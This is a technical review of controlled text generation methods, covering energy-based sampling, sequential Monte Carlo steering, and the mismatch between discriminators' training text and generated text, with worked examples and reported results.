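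PPLM also tests a complaint that Zhang and colleagues later dropped, that the generator and classifier exchange too little information. Its classifier takes the generator's hidden states as input and sends gradients back into them, but fluency still suffered. The sentiment classifier was also trained on film reviews, which didn't match prompts such as "The potato".

### An energy for the whole text

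A different approach is to define the desired distribution over complete texts and then look for a way to sample from it:

target(x) = P(x) × exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here x is a complete text, P(x) is its probability under the generator, and E(x) is its energy, which is lower when the text meets the requirements better. Z is the sum of P(x) × exp(−E(x)) over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If E(x) = −λ log P(a | x), then P(x) × exp(−E(x)) becomes P(x) × P(a | x)^λ. This is the usual product of generator and discriminator probabilities, applied once to the finished text instead of at every token. Developers impose several requirements by adding the requirements' energies.

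*Mix and Match* (Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2022) scores complete texts because attributes such as sentiment belong to a text as a whole, while token-by-token methods need discriminators trained on fragments. Scoring complete texts removes the need for such discriminators, but turning the scores into probabilities requires a normalizing constant, Z, that is infeasible to compute because it sums over all possible texts.

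Comparing two texts does not require Z, because it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose λ is 1. One text has probability 0.002 under the generator and a 0.9 chance of being positive, while another has probability 0.004 and a 0.2 chance. The products are 0.0018 and 0.0008, so the first text should appear 2.25 times as often.

Mix and Match builds a text through many such comparisons. It uses BERT, a model that fills gaps from the words on both sides, in place of a left-to-right generator. BERT's fluency score becomes part of the energy, alongside the classifier's score. The method starts with a prompt followed by a fixed number of blanks. At each step it masks one position at random, draws a replacement word from BERT's probabilities q, and accepts it with probability

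min(1, [exp(−E(new text)) × q(old word)] / [exp(−E(old text)) × q(new word)])

A replacement that lowers the energy is therefore more likely to be accepted. The q terms correct for BERT proposing some words more often than others. The process, a form of Metropolis–Hastings sampling, goes through the whole text 8 to 15 times.

Mireshghallah and colleagues compared Mix and Match with PPLM on sentiment. Judges found Mix and Match more fluent in 71 per cent of comparisons at 12 tokens and 63 per cent at 20, but only 47 per cent at 50. PPLM, which is built on a model like GPT-2, had better GPT-2 perplexity at every length, while Mix and Match, which is built on a model like BERT, had a better BERT score.

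In 20-token texts generated by Mix and Match, the classifier in the method's energy function detected the intended sentiment 96 per cent of the time, but an outside classifier detected it only 66 per cent of the time. For PPLM's texts, the same two classifiers gave 75 and 58 per cent. The larger drop for Mix and Match suggests that some of its success was specific to the classifier in its energy function, a problem that scoring whole texts does not prevent.

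In topic control, FUDGE scored higher than Mix and Match for topic words (1.45 against 1.21), but judges preferred Mix and Match's fluency in 64 per cent of comparisons. Generating a 20-token text took 8 seconds with Mix and Match, 16 with PPLM and 0.4 with FUDGE.

### Following the gradient of the energy

Changing one word at a time can trap the search near its starting point. Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, revise all positions together. COLD replaces each word with a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary, so that the energy has a gradient. It then repeats the update

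y ← y − η × (gradient of the energy) + random noise

where y holds all the scores and η is the step size. The procedure, called Langevin dynamics, ran for 2,000 steps in their experiments, with noise that shrank over time. The noise lets the process sample from the distribution instead of sliding to the nearest minimum.

The result is still a table of scores, and picking the highest-scoring token at each position can produce clumsy text. COLD therefore chooses tokens from left to right. At each position, it considers only the generator's most likely tokens given the words already chosen, and picks the one with the highest score in the table. This helps keep the text fluent, but the final text is no longer an exact sample from the energy's distribution.

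Because COLD works on the whole text, it can fit a sentence between a fixed beginning and a fixed ending. Judges rated the overall coherence of its stories 2.96 out of 5, compared with 2.70 when the generator saw only the beginning. In a task that required including a given set of words, COLD covered 94.5 per cent of them, against 91 per cent for NeuroLogic, a search method designed for that purpose, but its fluency was rated lower, at 2.07 out of 3 against 2.53. In a separate speed test with the largest GPT-2, COLD took over 30 seconds to generate each text.

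*BOLT* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) attributes the slowness to adjusting positions without using the dependencies between neighbouring words. It keeps ordinary left-to-right decoding but adds an adjustable bias to each token's logit at each position. The generator writes a complete text with the current biases, the energy function scores it, and BOLT uses the gradient of that score to adjust the biases for the next attempt. It stops when a text meets the requirement or when it reaches the maximum number of attempts. BOLT searches for one low-energy text rather than sampling from the target distribution.

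The BOLT paper compared its method on sentiment with three energy-based methods, including COLD and MuCola, a relative of COLD that updates the vectors representing words. Judges compared text from every method except COLD and picked the most fluent.

| Method | Intended sentiment (outside classifier) | Intended sentiment (judges) | Judged most fluent | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
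| COLD | 55.1% | – | – | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| MuCola | 86.6% | 65.0% | 10.0% | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Mix and Match | 85.0% | 33.9% | 15.6% | 66.8 | 1.6 |
| BOLT | 80.1% | 56.7% | 74.4% | 8.1 | 13.8 |

BOLT was much more fluent and much faster, but had somewhat less control over the text. Its advantage in fluency disappeared when each sentence had to contain an average of 4.5 given words. It included 99 per cent of these words, but its perplexity was 34.6, compared with 18.6 for COLD. Liu, Khalifa and Wang attribute the higher perplexity to the extra rounds of optimization, which disrupt the generator's usual output.

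### Why good tokens can add up to the wrong texts

Token-by-token steering takes little computation, but it can miss the whole-text target distribution even when every text it produces has the attribute. This happens because it rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 at every step.

Suppose the prefix is "The meal was" and the generator adds two words. The first is "not" or "very", each with probability 0.5. After "not", the second word is "good" with probability 0.9 or "bad" with probability 0.1. After "very", it is "good" with probability 0.8 or "bad" with probability 0.2. A checker accepts only positive texts.

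| Text | Generator's probability | Passes? | Correct target | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 0.45 | no | 0 | 0 |
| not bad | 0.05 | yes | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| very good | 0.40 | yes | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| very bad | 0.10 | no | 0 | 0 |

The correct target keeps the two passing texts in their original proportions, 0.05 to 0.40, so "not bad" should appear one time in nine. If the decoder applies the checker after each word, both first words pass, because either can still lead to a positive text, and each keeps its probability of 0.5. At the second word, the decoder removes the failing option and raises the remaining one to 1. After "not", this raises the probability of an acceptable continuation from 0.1 to 1, so "not bad" appears half the time.

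Token-by-token decoding is exact when each prefix's score is the forecast that Bayes' rule requires, as Loula, LeBrun and colleagues note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025). In the example, the forecasts are 0.1 after "not" and 0.8 after "very". Multiplying them by the first-word probabilities gives 0.05 and 0.40, which are in the correct proportion.

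Even with perfect forecasts, adding a control strength makes the results differ again. Squaring the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.8 at the first word reduces the probability of "not bad" to about 1.5 per cent, but squaring the checker's score for the finished text changes nothing, because a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0.

### Carrying several drafts at once

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects the error by keeping the information that rescaling throws away. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (2023) proposed it as an alternative to standard decoding. The method writes several drafts in parallel, called particles, and gives each a weight. It repeats three steps until every draft is complete:

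1. *Extend.* Add a token to each unfinished draft, drawn from the generator or from a steered version of it.
2. *Reweight.* Multiply each draft's weight by a factor that corrects for the difference between the distribution that supplied the token and the target.
3. *Resample.* Draw a new set of drafts in proportion to the weights, so that promising ones multiply and poor ones tend to disappear.

In the example, five of ten drafts might begin with "not" and the other five with "very". After the second word, they read "not bad" and "very good". Each draft's weight is the total probability of the acceptable second words, which was 0.1 after "not" and 0.8 after "very". The weights add up to 0.5 for the five "not bad" drafts and 4 for the five "very good" drafts, so resampling should leave about one "not bad" and nine "very good", close to the correct mix.

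The steps can also use a discriminator's forecasts. In Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, a "twist function" ψ scores each prefix, and the best possible ψ is the expected final score. They treat FUDGE's classifier as one way to learn it. If the generator itself supplies the tokens, the reweighting step is

weight ← weight × ψ(prefix with the new token) / ψ(prefix before it)

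A draft's weight doubles when a new token raises the discriminator's forecast from 0.4 to 0.8. At the last token, the true score of the finished text replaces the forecast. The intermediate forecasts cancel when the weight updates are multiplied together, so an inaccurate discriminator doesn't change the target distribution, but it may cause resampling to discard drafts that would have scored well.

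In theory, enough drafts therefore make up for a poor discriminator, but the number needed may be too large to be practical. Loula and colleagues note that it grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target distribution and the distribution that supplies the drafts.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling*, derive the weights for several targets, including P(x) × exp(r(x)), where r is an outside score. This is the energy formula with r = −E. Their experiments tested whether sampling could improve answers to mathematics and science questions by favouring texts to which the model assigns high probability, and used no attribute classifier.

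He et al. compared rescaling probabilities at each token with rescaling them over the whole text. Standard low-temperature sampling raises each token's probability to a power, here 4, and rescales at every step. Their method instead used sequential Monte Carlo to target the fourth power of the whole text's probability. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 68.5 per cent on the MATH500 problem set with low-temperature sampling and 77.0 per cent with sequential Monte Carlo.

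Sequential Monte Carlo had a better target, but it also used more computation because it worked with 15 drafts. Best-of-N, which writes several complete answers and keeps the most probable, did about as well. He and colleagues accept that best-of-N may be enough when only one good answer matters. They also found that the drafts in sequential Monte Carlo tended to become alike. A second method, replica exchange, began with a weaker answer but kept more variety. It holds drafts of different lengths and repeatedly proposes to extend a shorter one while cutting back a longer one.

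Loula and colleagues separated the effect of correct weighting from that of extra information. On four tasks, including writing database queries and Python programs, they combined grammar rules with slower checks, such as running an unfinished program to look for errors. With ten drafts, the full method raised accuracy from 53 to 62 per cent on database queries and from 6 to 42 per cent on translating goals into a planning language.

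Correct weighting alone contributed little of this improvement. Added to grammar rules, it raised accuracy on database queries from 56 to 60 per cent and made no significant difference to the planning task. The slower checks and resampling usually helped more. Loula and colleagues suggest that token-by-token rescaling may do less harm in code than in ordinary prose, so correct weighting may help more on tasks such as sentiment control.

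McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues (2026) compare their method directly with FUDGE on ordinary language in *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They steered a chatbot's replies towards grammar that learners need to practise, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb in "-ing". Short programs, most written by a larger language model, checked each draft for early signs of the construction and then checked the finished reply. Glandorf and colleagues had earlier used FUDGE with trained classifiers for the same task and the same 8-billion-parameter model.

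When asked for one to six constructions, FUDGE produced an average of 69 per cent of them. Sequential Monte Carlo produced 49 per cent with one draft, 68 with four, 72 with eight and 78 with 32. Using 32 drafts instead of one lowered each of four quality ratings, given by a language model, by less than 0.2 points. The comparison does not show that whole-text weighting caused the improvement over FUDGE, because sequential Monte Carlo also used programs where FUDGE used classifiers, and FUDGE wrote only one text at a time.

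In another experiment, using eight drafts raised the result for a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 58 to 98 per cent, above the 96 per cent that an earlier study reported for a model 140 times larger. Speed limits the number of drafts. With 32 drafts, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 60 words a minute, slower than the 70 to 90 that McCurdy and colleagues give as learners' reading speed.

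## The gap between the discriminator's training text and the generator's text

Developers usually train discriminators on labelled human writing, such as film reviews or online comments, but during decoding the discriminators score the generator's text.

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, define this mismatch formally. Let P_D(x) be the probability of a text x in the labelled data, and P_G(x) its probability when the generator answers a given prompt. Texts and their labels then follow two distributions:

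labelled data: P_D(x) × P(a | x)

generator's text: P_G(x) × P(a | x)

The factor P(a | x) is the same in both, because a finished text is equally positive whoever wrote it. The distribution gap is the difference between P_D and P_G. Training minimizes the discriminator's average error on texts from P_D, so it does little to correct errors on texts that are common in P_G but rare in P_D.

The gap comes partly from subject matter, since film reviews contain little about potatoes or tax law, and partly from authorship. People online make spelling mistakes and use slang, while a language model's text is usually tidier but may repeat itself. Neither difference would affect a discriminator that had learned P(a | x) perfectly for every possible finished text.

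Even that discriminator would score prefixes poorly, because reviewers and the generator continue the same prefix differently. This difference caused the error in the meal example, where the discriminator scored "fine" at 0.5 instead of 0.8. Training on more reviews would make the 0.5 estimate more precise without moving it toward 0.8.

### A cue that holds only in the training text

Suppose a discriminator has learned sentiment from film reviews, where "unpredictable" is praise and "predictable" is a complaint, and we use it to steer a generator towards positive text about cars. After "The steering is", the generator assigns probability 0.8 to "predictable" and 0.2 to "unpredictable". The true probability that the text is positive is 0.9 with "predictable" and 0.1 with "unpredictable", but the discriminator estimates 0.2 and 0.8.

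| | Unsteered | Strength 1 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "unpredictable" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Texts that are really positive | 74% | 50% | 15% |
| Positive texts by the discriminator's estimate | 32% | 50% | 76% |

Steering towards positive text makes the output more negative, and raising the control strength strengthens this effect. A developer who measured success with the same discriminator would see only improvement.

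Zheng and colleagues created a similar failure with toxicity. In some forums, toxic posts contain more grammatical errors than civil ones, so a classifier may treat good grammar as a sign of harmlessness. Such a classifier would let through grammatical insults written by a language model. The team used GPT-3 to insert errors into toxic comments from a news site and trained a classifier on the result. In the test data, the harmless comments had the errors instead. The classifier was right only 6 per cent of the time, far below chance. The team had also flipped a quarter of the labels to make grammar a more useful cue, so a typical classifier may not fail this badly.

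The proposed remedy, invariant learning, divides the training data into groups that differ in the strength of the misleading cue. It then trains a single classifier to do as well as possible in every group at once, which discourages reliance on a cue that works better in some groups than in others. Grouping the comments by number of grammatical errors raised accuracy to 16 per cent, which is still very poor.

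The team also trained classifiers on unaltered comments and tested them on GPT-3 text labelled by people. The ordinary classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall (maximum 1), of 0.54 when GPT-3 continued sentences from the web. The score was 0.16 when GPT-3 completed a template about a professional's offensive remark in a heated conversation. Because GPT-3 generated both sets of text, the size of the gap depends on the prompt as well as the model. F1 also depends on how common toxic texts are, but the classifier's loss, which measures error in its probabilities, was also higher on the template completions (0.99 against 0.64).

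Invariant learning did not significantly improve results when the team chose the method's settings using only the original comments. When they chose the settings using labelled GPT-3 text, one version reduced the loss on the template texts from 1.02 to 0.69. The method therefore still needed some labelled text from the generator. These experiments tested classifiers for filtering finished texts, so they don't measure the further errors that arise when a discriminator scores prefixes.

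### Discriminators that worked on unfamiliar text

Dathathri and colleagues concluded that a classifier trained on text from another domain can still provide useful gradients. PPLM's sentiment classifier, trained on film reviews, doubled the share of texts with the intended sentiment on unrelated prompts, though the texts were less fluent.

"Plug and Play Language Models" reports the same finding for toxicity. Its classifier learned from online comments. On strings that other researchers had optimized to make GPT-2 produce racist output, PPLM reduced the share of toxic output from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent. On three short, ordinary prompts, the share fell for two and rose from 8 to 10 per cent for the third.

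A mismatched discriminator can work because its scores only need to be proportional to the correct ones across the candidates, so errors do harm only when they change the ratios between scores. For example, "delicious" is more positive than "disgusting" in almost any subject, but whether "predictable" is more positive than "unpredictable" depends on the subject.

In *Sequentially Controlled Text Generation*, Spangher, Hua and colleagues (2023) found that even a weak discriminator can give accurate control. They wanted each sentence of a news article to play a specified role, such as reporting the main event or evaluating it. Their discriminator's F1 score averaged only 0.61 over the roles, whereas by their account earlier discriminators used for steering scored above 0.8. As in FUDGE, their discriminator scored GPT-2's 200 most likely next tokens.

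Two annotators with journalism experience judged articles generated to match the headlines and role sequences of ten real articles. Unsteered GPT-2, which received only the headline, gave 20 per cent of sentences the intended role. Steering raised this to 44 per cent when the discriminator used only the current sentence's role, and to 67 per cent when it used the whole sequence. GPT-2 fine-tuned to follow role labels in its input reached at most 47 per cent. Grammar ratings also rose, from 4.2 out of 5 without steering to 4.7 with the whole sequence.

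Spangher and colleagues suggest that a weak discriminator can still tell which of two candidates fits better. Their best result was 89 per cent, close to the 93 per cent for human-written articles, but it required a second system that rewrote each sentence. That system alone raised unsteered GPT-2 from 20 to 64 per cent. The experiment is better evidence about weak discriminators than about mismatched ones, because the GPT-2 that the team had fine-tuned on news both supplied the discriminator's features and wrote the articles.

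### Using the generator's own features

*Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* attributes the limits of earlier methods to the distribution gap and proposes the Gemini Discriminator (unrelated to Google's later Gemini models). This discriminator is still trained on labelled reviews and news articles, but its inputs are GPT-2's hidden states for those texts. Because GPT-2 was trained on a wide range of text, these features should transfer better from reviews to the generator's output.

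Computing new hidden states for every candidate token would be slow, so Gemini has two parts:

1. GPT-2 processes a labelled text and produces a hidden state after each token.
2. A "normal" discriminator learns to predict the label from these states.
3. A "faster" discriminator learns to reproduce the normal one's score for a token from the hidden state before it and the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers that represents it.
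4. During decoding, GPT-2 processes the prefix once, and the faster discriminator scores all the candidates from that one hidden state.

Generation with Gemini took 0.077 seconds per token, compared with 0.030 for GPT-2 alone and 0.193 for GeDi. For sentiment, the paper compared Gemini with a recurrent network that does not use GPT-2's features, and with a version of Gemini whose faster discriminator learned directly from the labels.

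| Discriminator | Accuracy on film reviews | Texts with intended sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate recurrent network | 88.4% | 96.5% | 38.2 |
| Gemini | 89.2% | 98.7% | 19.0 |
| Gemini without the normal discriminator | 92.8% | 90.9% | 44.6 |

Gemini and the recurrent network classified reviews almost equally well, but text steered with Gemini had half the perplexity. The paper attributes the improvement to a smaller mismatch between the discriminator's training text and the generator's text. The most accurate classifier steered worst, so accuracy on labelled reviews is a poor predictor of how well a discriminator will steer.

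The last row also weakens the paper's explanation. The version without the normal discriminator used GPT-2's features too, but it steered sentiment worse than the separate network did and topics slightly better. Learning from the normal discriminator therefore seems to have contributed much of the gain. It also made the scores less extreme. For "The food is awful but the service is nice", the final estimate of positive sentiment was 0.002 from the separate network, 0.000 from the version without the normal discriminator, and 0.581 from Gemini. The sentence is ordinary English, so a difference between human and machine text can't explain the extreme scores. Gemini's output was also less varied than the recurrent network's, and repetitive text tends to have lower perplexity.

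### Training on the generator's own samples

A more direct fix is to replace the training text with samples from the generator. Meng and colleagues' method is called NADO (Neurally-Decomposed Oracle) because a small network breaks down the checker's result for a complete text into a score for each token. The derivation of their steering rule shows why the training samples should come from the generator.

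Let C(y) be 1 if the complete text y passes and 0 if it fails. Let R(prefix) be the chance that the generator, completing the prefix without steering, produces a text that passes. The target distribution q keeps the passing texts in their original proportions:

q(y) = P(y) × C(y) / R(start)

R(start) is the generator's success rate before it has written anything, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To find how often texts from q begin with a particular prefix, we add up q(y) over all the texts that begin that way. The generator writes the prefix with probability P(prefix) and then succeeds with probability R(prefix), so

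q(prefix) = P(prefix) × R(prefix) / R(start)

The same formula holds when the prefix is one token longer. Dividing the longer prefix's probability by the shorter one's gives the probability of the next token:

q(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) = P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × R(x₁…xᵢ) / R(x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

A token that raises the success rate from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore becomes 1.5 times as likely. R describes what this particular generator would write next, so the natural way to estimate it is to let the generator write:

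1. The unsteered generator writes several complete texts for each training input.
2. The checker labels each one as a pass or a fail.
3. The network learns to predict that label from every prefix of the text.
4. During decoding, the network's estimates take the place of R in the formula.

If the generator's text almost never passes, the samples contain too few successes to learn from. In that case, Meng and colleagues let a partly trained network steer the sampling, and weight each sample to correct for the steering. They tested this on a GPT-2 that had to write sentences containing given words without seeing those words, so only NADO could supply them. The share of the given words that appeared in the sentences rose from 8.5 to 96.1 per cent.

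They also prove a limit on how far the network's errors can move the output distribution from the target. If every estimate is within a factor δ of the true success rate, the KL divergence between the target and actual distributions over texts of L tokens is less than (2L + 2) ln δ. If the estimates also have the averaging property from the meal example, the limit is 2 ln δ at any length. For δ = 1.1 and L = 20, the two limits are 4.0 and 0.19.

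The closest comparison involving a mismatched discriminator uses Yang and Klein's formal translation task. FUDGE's classifier was trained on human writing about other subjects, while NADO was trained on 80,000 of the generator's own translations, labelled by a formality classifier trained on the same human writing.

| Method | BLEU | Formality |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 17.0 | 0.45 |
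| FUDGE | 18.0 | 0.51 |
| NADO | 20.8–21.0 | 0.52–0.54 |

Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement to closing the gap. Translation quality rose much more than formality did, and it may also have helped that NADO's network receives both the Spanish sentence and the English prefix, while FUDGE's classifier receives only the English.

NADO also closes only part of the gap. It corrects the forecast of how the generator will continue, but the classifier that labels the finished samples still learned from other text. NADO cannot correct that classifier's wrong labels, so it will learn any misleading cues the classifier uses. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that NADO tends to remove words such as "hmm" and "gonna", which lower the formality score.

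### Moving the discriminator's knowledge into a prompt

In *DisCup*, Zhang and Song (2022) repeat the objection to separation that they and their co-authors raised in the survey. They argue that methods with a separate guide control text well but reduce its quality, because the guide is "decoupled from the generator". They compared several methods on positive continuations of neutral prompts, using film reviews as the sentiment training data.

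| Method | Positive texts | Perplexity | Texts with film words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of the generator | 61.8% | 41.9 | 4.2% |
| Ordinary prompt-tuning | 78.1% | 38.2 | 69.6% |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 123.6 | 3.1% |
| DExperts | 94.5% | 60.6 | 3.5% |
| FUDGE with a whole-text classifier | 96.9% | 228.8 | 1.8% |
| DisCup | 95.0% | 48.7 | 3.2% |

The three methods with a separate guide had stronger control and higher perplexity than the first two methods in the table. But human judges saw little difference in fluency, giving DExperts 6.5 and ordinary prompt-tuning 6.4. The evidence that using a separate guide makes text read worse is therefore mainly the higher perplexity.

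Prompt-tuning leaves the generator frozen and learns a short series of artificial tokens to put before the input. Because these tokens ordinarily learn to imitate the training text, most of the resulting texts mentioned films. DisCup trains them differently:

1. A classifier learns to recognize the attribute from labelled text.
2. The frozen generator processes the beginning of a training text and proposes its most likely next tokens.
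3. The classifier scores the text with each candidate added.
4. Training adjusts the artificial tokens to make high-scoring candidates more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

DisCup takes its candidate tokens from the generator rather than the film reviews, which keeps film vocabulary out of its output. The developer can discard the classifier after training. DisCup needs about ten artificial tokens and took 0.94 seconds to write 20 tokens, compared with 0.78 seconds for the generator alone and 2.54 for DExperts. Judges rated its text higher than DExperts' text for sentiment (7.8 against 5.8) and fluency (6.9 against 6.5).

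DisCup does not remove the mismatch in the classifier's training text. Its classifier learned from film reviews, separately from the generator, as did the one that produced a perplexity of 229 when it steered directly. The improvement must therefore come from how DisCup uses the classifier's scores rather than from what the classifier learned. Zhang and Song also say that DisCup would be hard to apply to fine-grained tasks such as describing a table. In their view, tying the classifier more closely to the generator did not solve the problem that the survey linked to separating the two.

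### Prefixes that appear only during steering

Training the discriminator on the generator's unsteered text can leave another gap. Steering leads the decoder to prefixes that the generator would rarely write by itself, so the discriminator has seen few examples of them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Q♯* that a discriminator may be accurate on the generator's ordinary output and still fail on these prefixes.

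Their method uses a value function, a network that forecasts the final reward from a prefix. The correct value is

V(prefix) = η ln E[exp(r/η)]

where r is the reward for the finished text, η sets how closely the output must stay to the generator's own, and E is an average over the completions that the *unsteered* generator would write. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by exp(V/η), with V calculated after that token. The average uses unsteered completions even though the decoder will go on steering, just as R does in NADO.

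The training examples therefore need prefixes from the steered model and completions from the frozen one. Q♯ produces them in a loop:

1. The steered model writes the beginning of a text, up to a random point.
2. The frozen generator completes it.
3. The reward for the finished text becomes the training label for the prefixes from that point on.
4. The value function trains on all the examples collected so far, and the loop starts again.

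On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Q♯ was more accurate than two methods that train only on the frozen model's samples, and it stayed closer to the original generator. But those methods also average the reward r instead of exp(r/η), so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the new prefixes. On a path-finding task, Controlled Decoding, one of the two methods, did about as well as Q♯.

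Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*. They trained a value function on the frozen model's samples, used it to steer the model, and then trained it again on the steered texts. The second round raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1 in dialogue but made almost no difference in summarization (4.25 to 4.3). GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the steered dialogue to the unsteered model's in 78 per cent of comparisons, compared with 65 per cent for a FUDGE-style scorer, which needed an eighth of the training computation.

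Unlike Q♯, this method lets the steered model finish its own texts. The labels therefore measure how often the steered model succeeds, which is not the probability that Bayes' rule requires. If the steered model can recover from almost any poor word, the value function will learn that poor words do little harm.

The same experiments suggest that the training samples need not come from the generator being steered. Liu, Li and colleagues trained a value function on text from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used it to steer Llama models of three sizes. The average reward rose by 11.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter model, 11.8 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 12.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model. In theory, the correct forecast differs between generators, but steering still produced large gains for these closely related models.

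Two methods avoid training a prefix scorer on a fixed set of samples. *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate component that selects tokens from a frozen model, rewarding it for the text its own choices produce. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) samples responses from the frozen model and scores them with a reward model only once they are complete. It therefore doesn't have to predict how the generator will continue, but the reward model can still score unfamiliar text incorrectly.

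## The gap between whole-text labels and single-token choices

A discriminator trained on the generator's own texts can still be poorly suited to steering. It may have learned from labels on whole texts, but during decoding it has to compare single tokens in the middle of a sentence.

Suppose a developer has the generator write 100,000 reviews, labels each one, and trains a classifier on the complete reviews. There is no distribution gap, but the classifier has never scored a review that stops after three words. A FUDGE classifier trained on prefixes of human film reviews has scored many fragments, but none written by the generator. NADO's training reduces both gaps.

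### When weak guidance is correct

A discriminator that gives every candidate token almost the same score may be working properly. Suppose half of the texts that a generator would write after "The film" are positive. A good discriminator then predicts a 0.5 probability that the finished text will be positive, and its prediction stays near 0.5 whether the next word is "was", "opens" or "stars". Bayes' rule multiplies each token's probability by the ratio of the prediction after the token to the prediction before it. That ratio is about 1 here, so the decoder should barely change the generator's probabilities.

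The rule also limits how much steering a whole text should receive. When the ratios for all its tokens are multiplied, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the final forecast divided by the first. For a text that starts with a forecast of 0.5 and turns out clearly positive, this is 1/0.5, so exact steering at strength 1 only doubles the text's probability. An even spread over 20 tokens would multiply each token's probability by about 1.04, though most of the increase should fall on the few words that make the text positive.

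Flat scores are a fault only when the prefix already contains evidence that the discriminator misses. One way to check is to train a second discriminator on prefixes and test whether it predicts the outcome better than the first when both score the same partial texts.

### What full-text training leaves undetermined

Much of the research on this gap uses reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt. People have marked one answer in each pair as better, and training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss:

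loss = −log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

Here r is the model's score and σ turns a difference between scores into a probability. A 2-point lead, for example, means an 88 per cent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The loss uses only the scores of complete answers.

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies such a reward model to prefixes without training it further. At each step, the decoder appends each of the generator's most likely tokens to the prefix and scores the result with the reward model. It then multiplies that score by a weight and adds it to the generator's score for the token.

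Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, object that training does not determine those prefix scores. They prove that a reward model trained to minimize the Bradley–Terry loss on full texts may give a prefix any score (Theorem 1).

The proof treats a text's score as the sum of its tokens' contributions. Suppose training has settled on a score of 2 for a four-token answer. Each token could contribute 0.5, giving prefix scores of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The contributions could also be 5, −9, 4 and 2, giving prefix scores of 5, −4, 0 and 2. Both sets produce the same loss, because the loss constrains only the sum of the four contributions.

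In one counterexample, every prefix scores 0 and the last token contributes the entire reward. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by exp(β × score), where β is the control strength, and exp(0) is 1. So after "The meal was", the generator's probabilities for "fine", "awful" and "superb" don't change.

The reward affects decoding only when the text can end. Suppose the generator has written "The meal was awful" and would stop there with probability 0.5, and the finished sentence has a reward of −2. At β = 1, steering cuts the chance of stopping to about 0.12, but it can't remove "awful", which has already been generated.

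The theorem shows only that the loss permits useless prefix scores, not that trained networks produce them. A network computes all its scores with the same parameters, so if "awful" lowers the score of a finished review, it may well lower the score of an unfinished one. In Zhang and Song's comparison, FUDGE used a classifier trained on whole texts. Its output had high perplexity, but it steered sentiment reliably, which it could hardly have done if the classifier's prefix scores were meaningless.

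### How informative the prefix scores of trained networks are

Two papers found that an ordinary reward model's score for the start of an answer correlates positively with its score for the full answer. *InCo-DPO* (2025), a paper on preference training, sampled five answers to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found a correlation of 0.81 between the reward for the first 100 tokens and the reward for the full answer. This figure is too high because some answers were shorter than 100 tokens and, for those answers, the two texts were identical. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) calculated the correlation separately for each of 100 prompts, so its result can't come from some prompts being easier than others.

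*TreeBoN* (2024), which describes a tree-search method, calls partial scores "chaotic and not accurate", but supports this with only two example answers. Rashid and colleagues ran a small human test on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut ten pairs to a quarter of their length, ten to half and ten to three quarters, and left ten whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model's preferences matched theirs 80 per cent of the time on whole summaries and 43 to 50 per cent on the shortened ones. With so few pairs, a handful of different choices would change these percentages substantially. The people may also have been guessing about the fragments, so even a perfect predictor of the finished summaries' quality would often have disagreed with them.

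*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports a much larger test. Nikulkov trained reward models on seven base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using 80,000 preference pairs. The standard models picked the preferred answer 84 to 94 per cent of the time when given complete answers, but only 48 to 60 per cent of the time when given the first half of each, where guessing would give 50. Models that Nikulkov also trained on prefixes reached up to 89 per cent on the same halves, so the halves contained evidence that standard training had not taught the models to use.

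These findings may be compatible. Nikulkov read the score at a middle token, where standard training doesn't use the reward model's output. If a system adds an end-of-text marker to the fragment, the reward model scores the fragment as a short finished answer, which is closer to what it was trained to score.

All these tests also compare different answers, whereas a decoder compares tokens that follow the same prefix. Steering results are more direct evidence. Khanov and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing among ten candidate tokens at each step. The average reward was 19.6 per cent higher than with greedy decoding. Because they used the same reward model for steering and evaluation, this is a poor test of quality, but it is a fair test of whether the reward model's scores for prefixes predict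 its scores for finished answers.

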